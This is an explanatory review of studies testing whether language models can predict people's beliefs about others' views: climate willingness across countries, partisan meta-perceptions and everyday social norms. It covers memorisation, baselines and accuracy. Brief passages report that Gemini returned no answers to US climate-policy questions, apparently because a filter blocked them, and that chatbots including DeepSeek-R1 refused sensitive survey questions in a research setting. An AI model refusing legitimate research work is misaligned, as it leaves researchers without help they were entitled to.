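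Claude does better on average error, where it beats the world average by 1.3 points. But the rule in the last row, which uses only p, has a smaller error than either Claude or the full regression. This comparison favours the rule because its two numbers were fitted to the same countries it is scored on, but the advantage is small with only two numbers and 125 countries.

Claude's most impressive result is therefore its average answer of about 43%, which was within 2 points of the true average even though the prompt contained no example of a country's guess.

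A different test, using countries where p is nearly the same, would show whether a model can distinguish between countries. In South Korea 70.9% of people would contribute and in Botswana 71.2%, but South Koreans guessed 34.5% on average and people in Botswana guessed 49.0%. Any rule based on p alone would predict almost the same guess for both. Across all 125 countries, p accounts for about 54% of the variation in average guesses, so a model that predicted part of the remaining 46% would add information the rule lacks. Powdthavee and Geiger could check this with their existing data by correlating each model's errors with those of the rule.

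### Could the models have remembered the survey?

Andre and colleagues published their results in February 2024. Of the four models, only GPT has training data that ends before then, so the two best models could both have seen the results. Powdthavee and Geiger acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out, but they argue that the models mostly inferred their answers.

One of their reasons is that the national perception gaps appear only in a figure and on an interactive website, where a text-trained model would be unlikely to pick them up. But the supplement to the survey paper lists actual willingness and the average guess for all 125 countries as text. It lists them twice, the second time without respondents who skipped either question. In March 2024, Our World in Data's *More people care about climate change than you think* (2024) also plotted both figures for every country and gave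 their world averages in the text.

A model could do well by remembering only the published world average of 43%, since guessing that for all 125 countries gives an average error of 5.9 points. Powdthavee and Geiger treat near-exact predictions for individual countries as the sign of memorisation, so their tests would miss such a model. Claude's answers also average about 43%, which could be a coincidence.

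The researchers tried to prevent recall by instructing the models, with every question, to treat the task as "a completely NOVEL scenario" and to use no memorised statistics. But the instruction also listed studies that the models must not cite, including those by Andre and Sparkman and their colleagues, and it named pluralistic ignorance. A prompt cannot remove what a model learned in training, and this one revealed what kind of error to expect.

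#### Removing and swapping information

The other evidence comes from exploratory tests in which the researchers changed the fullest prompt. When they removed actual willingness, the average error rose by 1 to 5 points. If the models had simply recalled each country's figure, this should have made little difference. The result suggests that the answers depended on actual willingness, but a model could use that input and still take the general level from memory.

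They also swapped information between countries. In one test, they gave poorer countries an income per person of $65,000 and richer ones $2,000. In another, they attached the names of poor countries to the facts about rich ones, and the reverse. Neither change affected the results much. The name swap is the best evidence against the model looking figures up by country. Two countries picked at random from the survey differ by about 8 points in their average guess, so a model that retrieved the figure for the wrong name would usually have made larger errors. The swap doesn't rule out memory of the world average, though, because that average is the same under any name.

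The test that reversed the willingness figures produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with the researchers' account. The prompt gave a figure of 15% for the 114 countries where more than half of people would really contribute, and 75% for the other 11. The researchers then scored the answers against people's real guesses. A model that reasoned from the figure in the prompt should do very badly because the figure is false. The simple rule from the table would give about 17% for most countries, and its average error would rise from 4 points to about 24.

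Claude's error barely changed. Its answers were about 5 points from the truth on average both before and after the reversal, so they moved by at most about 10 points on average, whereas the simple rule would have moved them by about 25. Such a small shift fits poorly with the paper's claim that the models weight actual willingness heavily.

The result has several possible explanations. Claude may have predicted that people guess around 40% even when a view is rare, since people do overestimate small proportions. No country in the survey comes close to 15% willingness, so nobody knows what people in such a country would guess. Claude might also have treated the false figure as implausible for a country it had other information about, or it might have remembered the usual answer. The error scores can't separate these possibilities, but the individual answers could help. If Claude answered about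 40% for nearly every country before and after the reversal, it was hardly using p at all.

#### Two weaker arguments

Powdthavee and Geiger make two further arguments against memorisation. The first is that the models' errors varied with countries' wealth and internet access, whereas they expect a model that relied on recall to be equally accurate everywhere. But recall can also vary in this way, because the web contains more text about some countries than others. The second is that Gemini, which has the most recent training data, performed worst. This is good evidence that Gemini did not recall the figures, or did not use them, but it is not evidence about Claude.

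Asking a model directly whether it remembers a survey doesn't settle the matter either. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) asked three models for the published figures for specific questions in named surveys, and allowed "unknown" as an answer. The models declined to give a figure in all 180 attempts. But when a separate test asked them for the source of an estimate, 30 of 90 replies named the correct survey or the organisation behind it. The study concludes only that it could not get the models to recite published tables. It does not rule out approximate knowledge, which would be enough in the 125-country test.

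### Where the predictions were worse

The models were less accurate in poorer countries and in countries where fewer people use the internet. Powdthavee and Geiger attribute this to the text models learn from, which contains less about places with little digital media. If they are right, the models are least reliable where surveys are also scarcest. The researchers therefore suggest treating predictions for such countries as provisional and spending survey money there first.

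Claude's errors were smallest in Europe and largest in Asia, but part of this pattern may have a simpler cause. Answering 41% for every country gives an average error of about 4 points in Europe and 9 in Asia, if Asia includes the Middle East, the Caucasus and Central Asia. European averages mostly lie close to 41%, while Asian ones range from 19.5% in Israel and 24.2% in Japan to 62.5% in Uzbekistan and 64.4% in Mongolia. A model whose answers vary too little between countries will therefore have larger errors in Asia, even if its training data contains just as much about Asian countries. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to compare each model's error with the fixed answer's error in the same country.

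National averages can also hide differences within a country. Powdthavee and Geiger cite earlier work on US climate policy in which the perception gap ranged from around 10 points in some regions to over 30 in others. They did not test whether a model can predict such differences or the distribution of individual guesses. The survey would allow a partial check of the distribution, because it reports the share of people who believe that at least half of their compatriots would contribute, which is only 30% worldwide and 8% in Japan. A campaign might care more about that share than about the average, since people may act differently once they believe they are in the majority.

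#### American climate policies

The study also tested the models on 24 items from three US surveys to see whether the results held for other questions. The items covered worry about climate change and support for policies such as a carbon tax, the Green New Deal and payments to farmers for storing carbon in soil. Llama had an average error of 3.7 points, Claude 8.3 and GPT 17.0. Gemini gave no answers, probably because a content filter blocked questions about policy.

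Of the two best models, Claude was more accurate than Llama across the 125 countries, but its error on the American questions was more than twice Llama's. A good score on one survey is therefore a poor guide to which model to use for another, at least among these four.

Llama's average error of 3.7 points should also be compared with a baseline. In the survey by Sparkman and colleagues, one of the three sources, Americans' average guesses for different policies ranged only from 37% to 43%, while actual support ranged from 66% to 80%. A model that answered 40% for all of those policies would be off by at most 3 points. Llama's result would be more impressive if its answers also reflected which policies Americans think are more popular, but the average error doesn't show whether they did.

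### Newer models and a cleaner test

Repeating the test with current models would show whether they score better, but not why. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives training cutoffs of April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, so both models could have seen the survey, its supplement and Powdthavee and Geiger's paper.

*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) is the closest later test, but it addresses a different question. It used a current model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to simulate the participants in two experiments on climate norms. In the first, researchers told some of the 4,003 American participants that 79% of Americans think people in their country should try to fight global warming. The second had 3,361 participants in 11 countries, all of whom believed in climate change, and some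 of them saw how many of their compatriots agreed with them. Shao and colleagues gave Sonnet each participant's earlier answers and had it respond once with the information about others' views and once without it.

The information shifted beliefs about norms by 0.065 standard deviations among the simulated participants and 0.351 among the human participants, more than five times as much. Shao and colleagues chose to emphasise this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. It does suggest that a model can give plausible second-order beliefs without changing them as people do when they learn the truth. This matters for anyone who wants to use a model to plan a campaign against misperceptions as well as to find them.

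Sonnet did better on a planned comparison, which tested whether the information made people more willing to speak up about climate change. It met the criterion for matching the human effect in three of four cases. But the human effects were small, so a forecast of no effect would have met the criterion in the same three cases. This is the same problem as with the fixed answer in the 125-country data.

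The study also found that Sonnet recognised the American experiment in all 20 attempts but never reproduced the published norm when asked for it. Recognising a study may still be enough for a model to guess the direction of its result.

Stronger models may not automatically be better at telling countries apart. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested how well four leading models predict how acceptable people in different societies find everyday behaviour. The predicted differences between societies were less than half as large as the measured ones. This result may not carry over to guesses about other people's willingness to pay, because it concerns judgements about behaviour.

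To exclude memory, researchers can use survey results that did not exist when the model was trained. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) did this for first-order opinions, using 250 questions from polls conducted in nine countries between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after every model in the study had been trained. The same approach would work for second-order beliefs if pollsters also asked people to guess the results. Researchers could then compare a model's accuracy on the new polls with that of the same simple baselines.

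Asking people what they think others believe takes little interview time. Andre and colleagues planned about a minute and a half for all four of their climate questions, including the one about other people. This makes predictions less useful for new surveys. Claude's best result required an up-to-date figure for actual willingness in each country, and a pollster who is already collecting that figure can usually also ask respondents to guess how willing others are. Predictions would be more useful for older surveys that measured opinions but never asked what people thought others' opinions were, since it is too late to ask.

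## Simulated partisans: how political parties see each other

Powdthavee and Geiger asked models directly for a population's average guess. Simulating respondents one by one adds a difficulty when they belong to political parties, because a model asked to answer as a Republican could reproduce either what Republicans say or what other people imagine Republicans say.

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, tested whether a model answers as a partisan would or as an outsider describing one. Most survey questions can't distinguish the two, because insiders and outsiders describe a group's views in much the same way. Members of both parties know, for example, that Republicans tend to favour lower taxes. Kang and colleagues therefore used questions on which surveys had found that partisans misjudge each other, such as how coldly the other party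 feels towards theirs. Real partisans exaggerate this coldness, so a model that answers as a partisan should exaggerate it too.

The human answers came from three American surveys. In 2018, 1,053 Democrats and Republicans said how warmly they felt towards each party and how warmly they thought the other party's members felt. In 2021, 1,536 partisans said whether they would support six undemocratic measures, such as ignoring court rulings by the other side's judges, and whether they thought most members of the other party would do the equivalent. In 2022, people compared Democrats and Republicans with other Americans on five traits, including honesty and intelligence.

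### Life stories as respondents

The method draws on the psychologist Dan McAdams's theory that people build their identity by telling themselves the story of their life. A language model first generates such stories by answering ten open questions from an American oral-history project, beginning with "tell me the story of your life" and continuing with friends, neighbourhood, politics, race and health. Each prompt includes all the earlier answers, and a full interview averages about 2,100 words. One of the invented people is a songwriter who was born in India, lives in New Jersey with his wife and three children, and describes himself as a moderate Democrat.

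Long generated texts tend to become inconsistent. For example, the model might describe a person's childhood in California and later write that the person has always lived in another state. A second model, Gemini 2.0, therefore checks each answer and rejects it if it contradicts earlier ones or contains stray material such as computer code or another speaker's remarks. The first model then writes a new answer. Kang and colleagues produced about 41,000 stories this way.

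They then estimated each invented person's age, gender, education, income, race and party. GPT-4o searched the person's story for explicit statements of these traits. When a story didn't state a trait, the researchers asked a model about it 40 times with the story in the prompt and used the frequency of each answer as its probability.

Finally, they paired every person in the human survey with one story. A pair's weight is the product of the probabilities that the story fits each of the person's traits. Suppose a story is 90% likely to describe a Republican, 80% likely to describe a woman and 50% likely to describe someone with a degree. For a Republican woman with a degree, its weight on those three traits is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. An algorithm found the one-to-one pairing with the highest total weight, and the model answered the survey with each person's matched story in its prompt.

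The researchers used base models, which have learned to continue text but have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. The chatbots they tried mostly invented life stories of young professionals in technology, and their survey answers sometimes ignored the life story and gave a general moral judgement instead. They also refused sensitive questions. For example, DeepSeek-R1 would not answer a question about reducing the number of polling stations in areas that support the other party, on the grounds that answering would endorse voter suppression.

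For comparison, Kang and colleagues tried much shorter descriptions with facts such as age, income and party, written as a list of questions and answers, a first-person biography ("I am a Republican") or a second-person one ("You are a Republican"). They also tried two other methods that use life stories. Anthology, an earlier method, has the model respond only to "Tell me about yourself", which gives a much shorter story. In the Generative Agent method, GPT-4o reads an interview, writes notes on it as an expert political scientist would, considers why the person might choose each survey option, and then predicts one.

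### Guessing how the other party feels

The meta-perception gap is the difference between how a party's members say they feel about the two parties and how the other party thinks they feel. It is positive when the guess is more extreme than the members' own answers. Each question had five answer options, from "very cold" to "very warm". Some simulated gaps exceed 4, the largest difference possible on one question, so the measure presumably combines several questions. Among human respondents, the gap for Republicans is 1.18. The table shows the simulated gaps for Republicans, and its last row gives each method's average distance from 1.18.

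| Model | List of questions and answers | "I am a Republican" | "You are a Republican" | Short story (Anthology) | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1.32 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 2.92 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.77 | −0.84 | −1.51 | 0.72 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2-72B | 4.45 | 3.71 | 3.32 | 2.13 | 2.72 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.50 | 0.73 | 3.03 | 0.81 | 1.06 |
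| Average distance from 1.18 | 2.17 | 1.13 | 1.42 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

With the plain descriptions, the result depended heavily on the model and the wording. When the description was a list of questions and answers, the gap ranged from −0.77 on Llama 3.1 70B to 4.50 on Qwen2.5-72B. On Llama, all three plain descriptions produced the wrong sign, meaning that simulated partisans expected the other side to judge more kindly than it did. Switching Qwen2.5 from the list to the first-person biography, which conveys the same kind of facts, lowered the gap from 4.50 to 0.73. A researcher with one model and one prompt might happen to get close to the human result, as with the second-person biography on Mixtral, but could not know this without the human survey.

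The interviews gave between 1.01 and 1.32 on four of the five models, including 1.06 on Qwen2.5, but 2.72 on Qwen2-72B. Because of Qwen2-72B, the interviews are on average hardly closer to the human figure than the short stories are, so most of the improvement over plain descriptions comes from using a story at all. Without that model, the average distance from the human figure is 0.12 for the interviews and 0.30 for the short stories.

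The method worked less well for Democrats. Among real Democrats, the gap had a Cohen's *d* of 0.76. With the interviews, *d* was 0.72 on Mixtral but between 0.14 and 0.52 on the other four models, which reproduced the direction of the error but understated its size.

The model simulates both the feelings and the guesses about them, so the gap between the two can be correct even when both are wrong, if the errors cancel out. The Wasserstein distance between simulated and human answers is a stricter test. On Qwen2.5, the distance for Republicans was nearly the same with the interviews (0.079) as with the first-person biography (0.080), although the gaps were 1.06 and 0.73. For Democrats, the interviews were clearly better, with a distance of 0.031 compared with 0.061 for the biography.

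Kang and colleagues also used Mistral-Small to examine which features of the stories mattered. A larger pool of stories and longer stories each brought the simulated answers closer to people's. Rejecting inconsistent answers reduced the Wasserstein distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

The survey's results were published in 2020, so they may have been in the models' training data. Recall can't be the whole explanation, because the same model gave very different gaps when only the description changed. But these tests don't rule out that a story helps a model apply something from its training data about how partisans misjudge each other.

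### Right averages, too little disagreement

The GPT-4o agents did badly on meta-perception. Their gap had the wrong sign for Democrats (−0.17) and was too small for Republicans (0.41). For the undemocratic measures, the gap is the difference between what one party expects most members of the other to support and what those members say they would support themselves. The agents' average gaps on these measures were much closer to the human ones.

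| | Gap, Democrats | Gap, Republicans | Cohen's *d*, Democrats | Cohen's *d*, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.445 | 0.398 | 1.89 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4o agents | 0.460 | 0.499 | 3.60 | 4.56 |

The agents' effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) are far too large because their answers vary too little. For Democrats, dividing the gap by *d* gives a standard deviation of about 0.24 for humans (0.445/1.89) and 0.13 for agents (0.460/3.60). The gap is nearly the same, but the agents' answers vary only about half as much, so *d* almost doubles. For Republicans, the agents' answers again vary about half as much as the humans', and the gap is also a quarter larger than the human one.

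If the answers followed bell curves, the human effect sizes would mean that the two distributions overlap by about a third. In the simulation, the overlap would be about 7% for Democrats and 2% for Republicans. Many people expect as little wrongdoing from the other party as its members admit to, but the simulated data alone would suggest that almost nobody does.

Kang and colleagues found that the agents rarely chose the most extreme options. A likely cause is that GPT-4o was instructed to predict one answer for each person. Suppose that among Republicans with similar life stories, a quarter would answer "never", half "probably not" and a quarter "probably". The best single prediction for each of them is "probably not". If the agents all give that answer, their average is exactly right, but the disagreement is lost. The base models instead gave a probability for every option, which preserves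 some of the spread. But the two approaches also used different models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of GPT-4o.

Life stories made less difference on this survey than on meta-perception. On Qwen2-72B, the gaps for the two parties were 0.38 and 0.37 with the interviews, and 0.34 and 0.33 with the plain list of questions and answers. For Republicans on Mixtral and Qwen2.5, the short stories came closer to the human gap than the interviews did.

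### More political detail, more extreme partisans

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, found that whether a fuller description helps depends on what it contains. They turned respondents' answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running voter survey, into statements such as "You are a strong Democrat". They described each respondent as hating any party or public figure the respondent had rated 10 or less on a scale from 0 to 100, and as loving any rated 90 or more.

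The simulated partisans then rated the parties on the same scale. With the full descriptions, the difference in warmth between their own party and the other was 15 points larger than in the survey, even though many of the descriptions included a rough version of the right answer. Removing the statements about love and hate brought the difference down to the survey's level. Also removing party membership and past votes made it smaller than in the survey.

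The judgements of character depended mainly on a different statement, the one giving party membership. With the full descriptions, every simulated Democrat called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats. Deleting the party membership statement changed these judgements, while deleting the love and hate statements barely affected them. No version of the description produced results that matched all the human benchmarks, so a researcher who adjusted the description until one result matched could still get others wrong. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, and Michailidis and colleagues obtained similar ones with GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small 3.2.

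The suggested cause is that the descriptions make politics too salient. A survey makes people take positions on matters they seldom think about, and a description turns each position into an instruction that applies all the time. The model then portrays an American who votes Republican every four years and otherwise ignores politics as someone who always has politics in mind. Adding "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" to the description did not weaken the effect. An interview about someone's childhood, friends and health may give politics a more realistic weight, which would help explain why the life stories worked better.

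Simulated partisans can also be too mild. When Kang and colleagues used base models with plain descriptions, simulated partisans' ratings of their own and the other party's traits differed far less than people's do. The gaps were between 0.05 and 0.69, against about 1.6 among people, and the interviews raised them only to between 0.70 and 1.32. The same party label can therefore produce partisans who are too mild or too hostile, depending on the model and description, so no fixed correction would work for both.

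Using larger models doesn't reliably fix this either. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) had models generate social networks and compared the party mix of people's contacts with what Americans report in the same voter survey. Some models separated Democrats and Republicans more than the survey does, and larger models were not necessarily closer to it. Both 2026 studies cover how partisans feel and whom they associate with, but not what one party thinks the other feels, so the meta-perception results still come only from models from 2024 and early 2025.

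### Where models place the parties

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked models for their own estimates instead of having them simulate respondents. They used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, nine of them with seven-point scales. On health insurance, for example, 1 stands for a government plan that covers everyone and 7 for private insurance. Survey respondents had placed both themselves and each party on the scale, while the models placed only the parties.

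People and models both tend to exaggerate how far apart the parties are. Jeoung and colleagues connect this with the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge a group by whatever distinguishes it from others. For example, red hair seems typical of the Irish because about 10% of people of Irish descent have it, compared with fewer than 2% of people worldwide. The stereotype is right that red hair is more common among the Irish, but it exaggerates the difference.

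The parameter gamma (γ) measures the exaggeration. For the party whose supporters have the higher average, the formula is:

perceived position = true position + γ × (true position − other party's true position)

If the true party averages are 5 and 3, a γ of zero gives an estimate of 5 for the higher party. Human respondents had an average γ of 0.44, which raises the estimate to 5 + 0.44 × 2, or about 5.9. GPT-4's average of 0.89 raises it to about 6.8. The six models' averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. A γ of 1.66 would raise the estimate to 8.3, beyond the end of the scale, so the 1.66 averages must come partly from topics on which the parties differ by less than two points.

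On a question about health insurance, Republicans' own answers averaged 4.9 and Democrats' 3.1, a difference of 1.8 points. People placed the two parties 2.25 points apart, at about 5.1 and 2.9. GPT-3.5 placed them 4.6 points apart, at 6.9 and 2.3, so it greatly overestimated how far apart Americans believe the parties are.

The averages can mislead because γ divides the error by the true difference between the parties, so it becomes very large when they hardly differ. On women's rights, Republicans averaged 2.83 and Democrats 2.56, and people placed the Republican Party at 3.74. This error of less than one point gives a γ of about 3.3. Abortion also raises the human average. Over the other eight topics, people's average γ falls from 0.44 to about −0.03, while GPT-4's is still 0.83. The human average of 0.44 therefore doesn't show how much people exaggerate in general, and people and GPT-4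 differ more on most topics than the overall averages suggest.

People's average γ is near zero on those eight topics partly because Jeoung and colleagues calculate γ from the Republican side alone. People placed the Democratic Party to the left of its own supporters on nine of the ten topics. On the eight topics, they exaggerated the distance between the parties mostly by placing the Democrats too far left.

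The benchmark has weaknesses too. Survey respondents described their own views, but people and models were asked about "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party". Politicians can hold more extreme positions than their voters, so people and models that rate a party as more extreme than its voters may be right about the party. A second problem, mainly for the models, is that the survey data pool many years of interviews, including answers to a question on whether women's place is in the home, while a model may describe the parties as they are now. Some of its apparent exaggeration could then be real change.

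Jeoung and colleagues also tried to reduce the exaggeration with prompts that explained the heuristic to the model, asked it for reasons, or had it revise its first answer. For GPT-4, each of these reduced their measure of stereotyping from about 115 to between 25 and 33. But this measure reflects how strongly answers concentrate on positions that distinguish one party from the other, not how close they are to the survey, so a low score doesn't guarantee that the model places a party accurately. Qwen2.5-72B scored 11 without any intervention, below the 18 calculated from the human answers, and still exaggerated the Republican position with a γ of 0.76.

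### Opinion, reputation or something in between

Models may confuse a group's opinion with its reputation because of their training text. Most text on the web doesn't state its author's demographics, and when a passage does name a group, an outsider may well have written it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that a model prompted with a group's name will therefore tend to write what outsiders think of that group.

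A series of studies with 3,200 participants covered 16 identities, such as women, Black men and people with impaired vision. Members of each group answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to check which set of answers four language models resembled more when answering as a member. On what it is like to belong to the group in America, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which is how a sighted person might imagine such an answer.

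The result varied by group and task. On political questions, the models' answers were closer to those of outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, but in 15 of 48 for White people. The effect did not appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive or rephrased it more positively. Wang and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do.

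The study did not test political parties, where the balance between text by a group and text about it might be different. Many people state their party when they argue online, so models see text from insiders, but opponents and journalists also write about each party constantly. One of the study's remedies may still be relevant. Giving the model a name common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, usually brought its answers closer to those of Black participants than the label "Black man" did. Names often accompany text people write themselves, whereas labels often accompany text about them. A first-person interview may work for the same reason.

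In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 500 American partisans six questions about buying environmentally friendly products. Participants gave their own answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to answer the same questions as a typical Republican or a typical Democrat.

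Real Republicans averaged 3.73, on the favourable side of the scale, while the simulated Republican scored 3.08. Democrats' guesses about Republicans were off by 1.49 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 for the model. If both effect sizes use the same standard deviation, Democrats guessed about 2.2 on average, which would mean they thought the typical Republican opposed such products. The simulated Republican therefore understated Republicans' support, but by less than Democrats did, and Democrats' guesses became more accurate after a ten-minute conversation with it.

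For Democrats, by contrast, the simulation was less accurate than Republicans' guesses. Democrats averaged 4.15 and the simulated Democrat scored 4.58, an error of 0.56 standard deviations. Republicans' guesses were off by 0.24 standard deviations.

A model asked for a group's opinion may thus return something like the group's reputation, but not necessarily its reputation among any particular people. GPT-4o's 3.08 would be about 0.6 points too low as an estimate of Republicans' views, and about 0.9 too high as an estimate of what Democrats believe those views to be. The mistake appears in the scores themselves and is hard to notice if a researcher checks only whether the model puts the parties in the right order, because opinion and reputation usually give the same order.

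Researchers could test for this confusion by asking a model, in separate prompts, what Republicans answer and what Democrats think Republicans answer. On the environmental questions, the correct replies are 3.73 and about 2.2, respectively. A model that gave roughly 3 to both would be using the same picture of Republicans for both questions, and a better description of the respondent would not necessarily correct this.

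## Predicting norms of everyday behaviour within and across societies

Everyday norms should be easier to predict than what partisans think of each other, because people mostly agree on them. Nearly everyone thinks laughing is more appropriate at a party than at a funeral, for example. Norms are also directly relevant to second-order beliefs, since a norm depends partly on what people believe others expect of them.

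According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes two expectations that lead people to follow a norm. An empirical expectation is the belief that enough other people follow the rule. A normative expectation is the belief that enough other people think one ought to follow it. Someone who joins the back of a queue expects others to queue too, and expects them to object to anyone who pushes in. Both expectations differ from a personal normative belief, which is what someone thinks people ought to do, whatever others think.

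Only the normative expectation is strictly a second-order belief, because an empirical expectation is about what others do and a personal normative belief is the person's own view. The distinction matters in practice, since discrimination in a 1969 study by Warner and DeFleur depended mainly on what people believed society expected of them rather than on what they personally thought right.

People's expectations of each other can also be wrong. In research that Dawes published in 1972, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. On Bicchieri's account, these mistaken beliefs alone could sustain a norm against renting to such couples. Brennan and colleagues' rival definition requires that many members of a group hold the matching attitude and that many of them know this, so a shared mistake would not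 be enough. A model that correctly predicted every landlord's own answer would still miss what landlords expect of each other.

### Average ratings in the United States

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as flirting at a job interview or playing cards in church. The study also had 555 American participants, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked language models to estimate each scenario's average rating, and averaged five answers per model.

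The researchers compared each model's average distance from the mean ratings with each participant's. Participants could give only whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the models' answers.

| Model | Average error, with decimals | Average error, whole numbers | Participants with a larger error, with decimals | Participants with a larger error, whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
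| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in average ratings between scenarios. GPT-5's accounted for 91%, so it was slightly better at ordering the scenarios, but its average error was slightly larger.

The largest errors often involved a behaviour that has a special meaning in one place. People rated reading in church at 6.4, probably because they thought of hymn books and scripture, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. People rated mumbling at the movies at 4.0, while all four models estimated less than 2. Mumbling usually sounds rude, but it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. The models' errors were positively correlated (0.29 to 0.60), so averaging several models would remove only part of the error.

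### Whether people and models did the same task

The comparison with individual participants is weak evidence that the models can predict norms better than people can, because only the models were asked to predict the average rating. Participants said how appropriate they themselves found each behaviour. The average rating for kissing at the movies was about 4.6. Suppose that half of the participants had rated it 7 and the other half 2, for an average of 4.5. Every participant would be 2.5 points from the average, and a model that answered 4.5 would outperform them all, even if they all knew what the average was.

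The average of a few people's ratings would also be more accurate than most individuals' ratings. A typical scenario's average rating was based on about 40 ratings and had a standard error of 0.32, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If individual ratings followed a bell curve, the mean of six or seven randomly chosen participants' ratings would be about as close to the overall average as GPT-4.5's estimates. That accuracy is useful, but lower than the phrase "better than all 555 participants" suggests.

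Häggström's blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025) describes people and models as doing the same task, and calls the game "rigged in favor of humans" because human answers define what is correct. But the models had one advantage, since only they were told what the target was. Häggström also correctly notes that predicting a norm is different from following it, and the study tested only prediction.

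Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but they defend the comparison. They argue that a rating of appropriateness reports what a person takes the shared norm to be, more than it expresses a personal preference, so each participant is estimating a common standard, much as the models are. If they are right, the average rating is close to an average second-order belief, and the study shows that models can predict such beliefs well; otherwise, the study is about first-order beliefs.

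The wording of the question gives the defence some support, because participants rated how appropriate a behaviour is in a situation, not whether they liked or minded it. Someone who doesn't mind belching in an elevator can still rate it inappropriate. For conventions like this one, people's own judgement of what is appropriate probably matches their idea of the norm.

The defence is harder to reconcile with the research on pluralistic ignorance, which Strimling and colleagues cite as evidence that people constantly infer others' attitudes when they make social judgements. Pluralistic ignorance can arise only if people give one answer for themselves and another for everyone else, as students do about campus drinking. If a student's own rating were simply an estimate of the shared standard, the two answers would match.

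Some of the same researchers later used a similar rating scale in a survey of 90 societies, reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). Participants first read a pledge explaining that careful answers were needed for "the most accurate measures of your opinions". The wording counts only slightly against the defence, because people can hold opinions about what the norm is. But it gave participants no reason to think they should estimate other people's answers.

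The defence is therefore plausible for settled conventions and weak for behaviour that people disagree about, which is where second-order beliefs are most likely to be wrong. To test it, researchers could ask half of a new sample for their own rating and the other half to guess the average rating. If the defence is right, the two sets of answers should have similar averages and a similar spread. If people know that their own views are unusual, the guesses should vary less than the ratings, and the model would outperform fewer people. Strimling and colleagues suggest that future studies give people and models the same prediction task.

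### Differences between 90 societies

A harder test for models uses the 90-society survey, in which 25,422 participants rated 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations. The researchers coded the six-point rating scale from −2.5 to 2.5. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, published in September 2026, three of them asked four models to estimate each society's average rating for each of the 150 scenarios.

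They scored the estimates within each society by checking whether a model gave high estimates to the scenarios that people there found acceptable. They scored them across societies by taking one scenario at a time, such as singing on a bus, and checking whether the model gave higher estimates for the societies that were more relaxed about it. They also compared how widely the predicted and measured averages for each scenario varied between societies. A ratio of predicted to measured variation below 100% indicates compression, meaning that the predictions varied less than the measurements.

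| Model | Predicted spread between societies, as a share of the measured spread | Average correlation across societies | Average correlation within a society | Respondents with a larger error than the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

The models predicted norms well within societies but poorly across them. The last column also shows that their advantage over individuals was smaller than in the American study, where GPT-5 beat at least 97.8% of participants. In this survey, it beat only 55% of respondents in the average society and as few as 5% in one society. The two surveys used different scenarios and scales, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to culture.

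Sampling error explains little of the poor result. The median society had 54 ratings per scenario, and it accounts for about a fifth of the measured variation between societies. Correcting for sampling error raises the predicted spread to 47–54% of the measured spread. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raises the correlations to 0.26–0.40.

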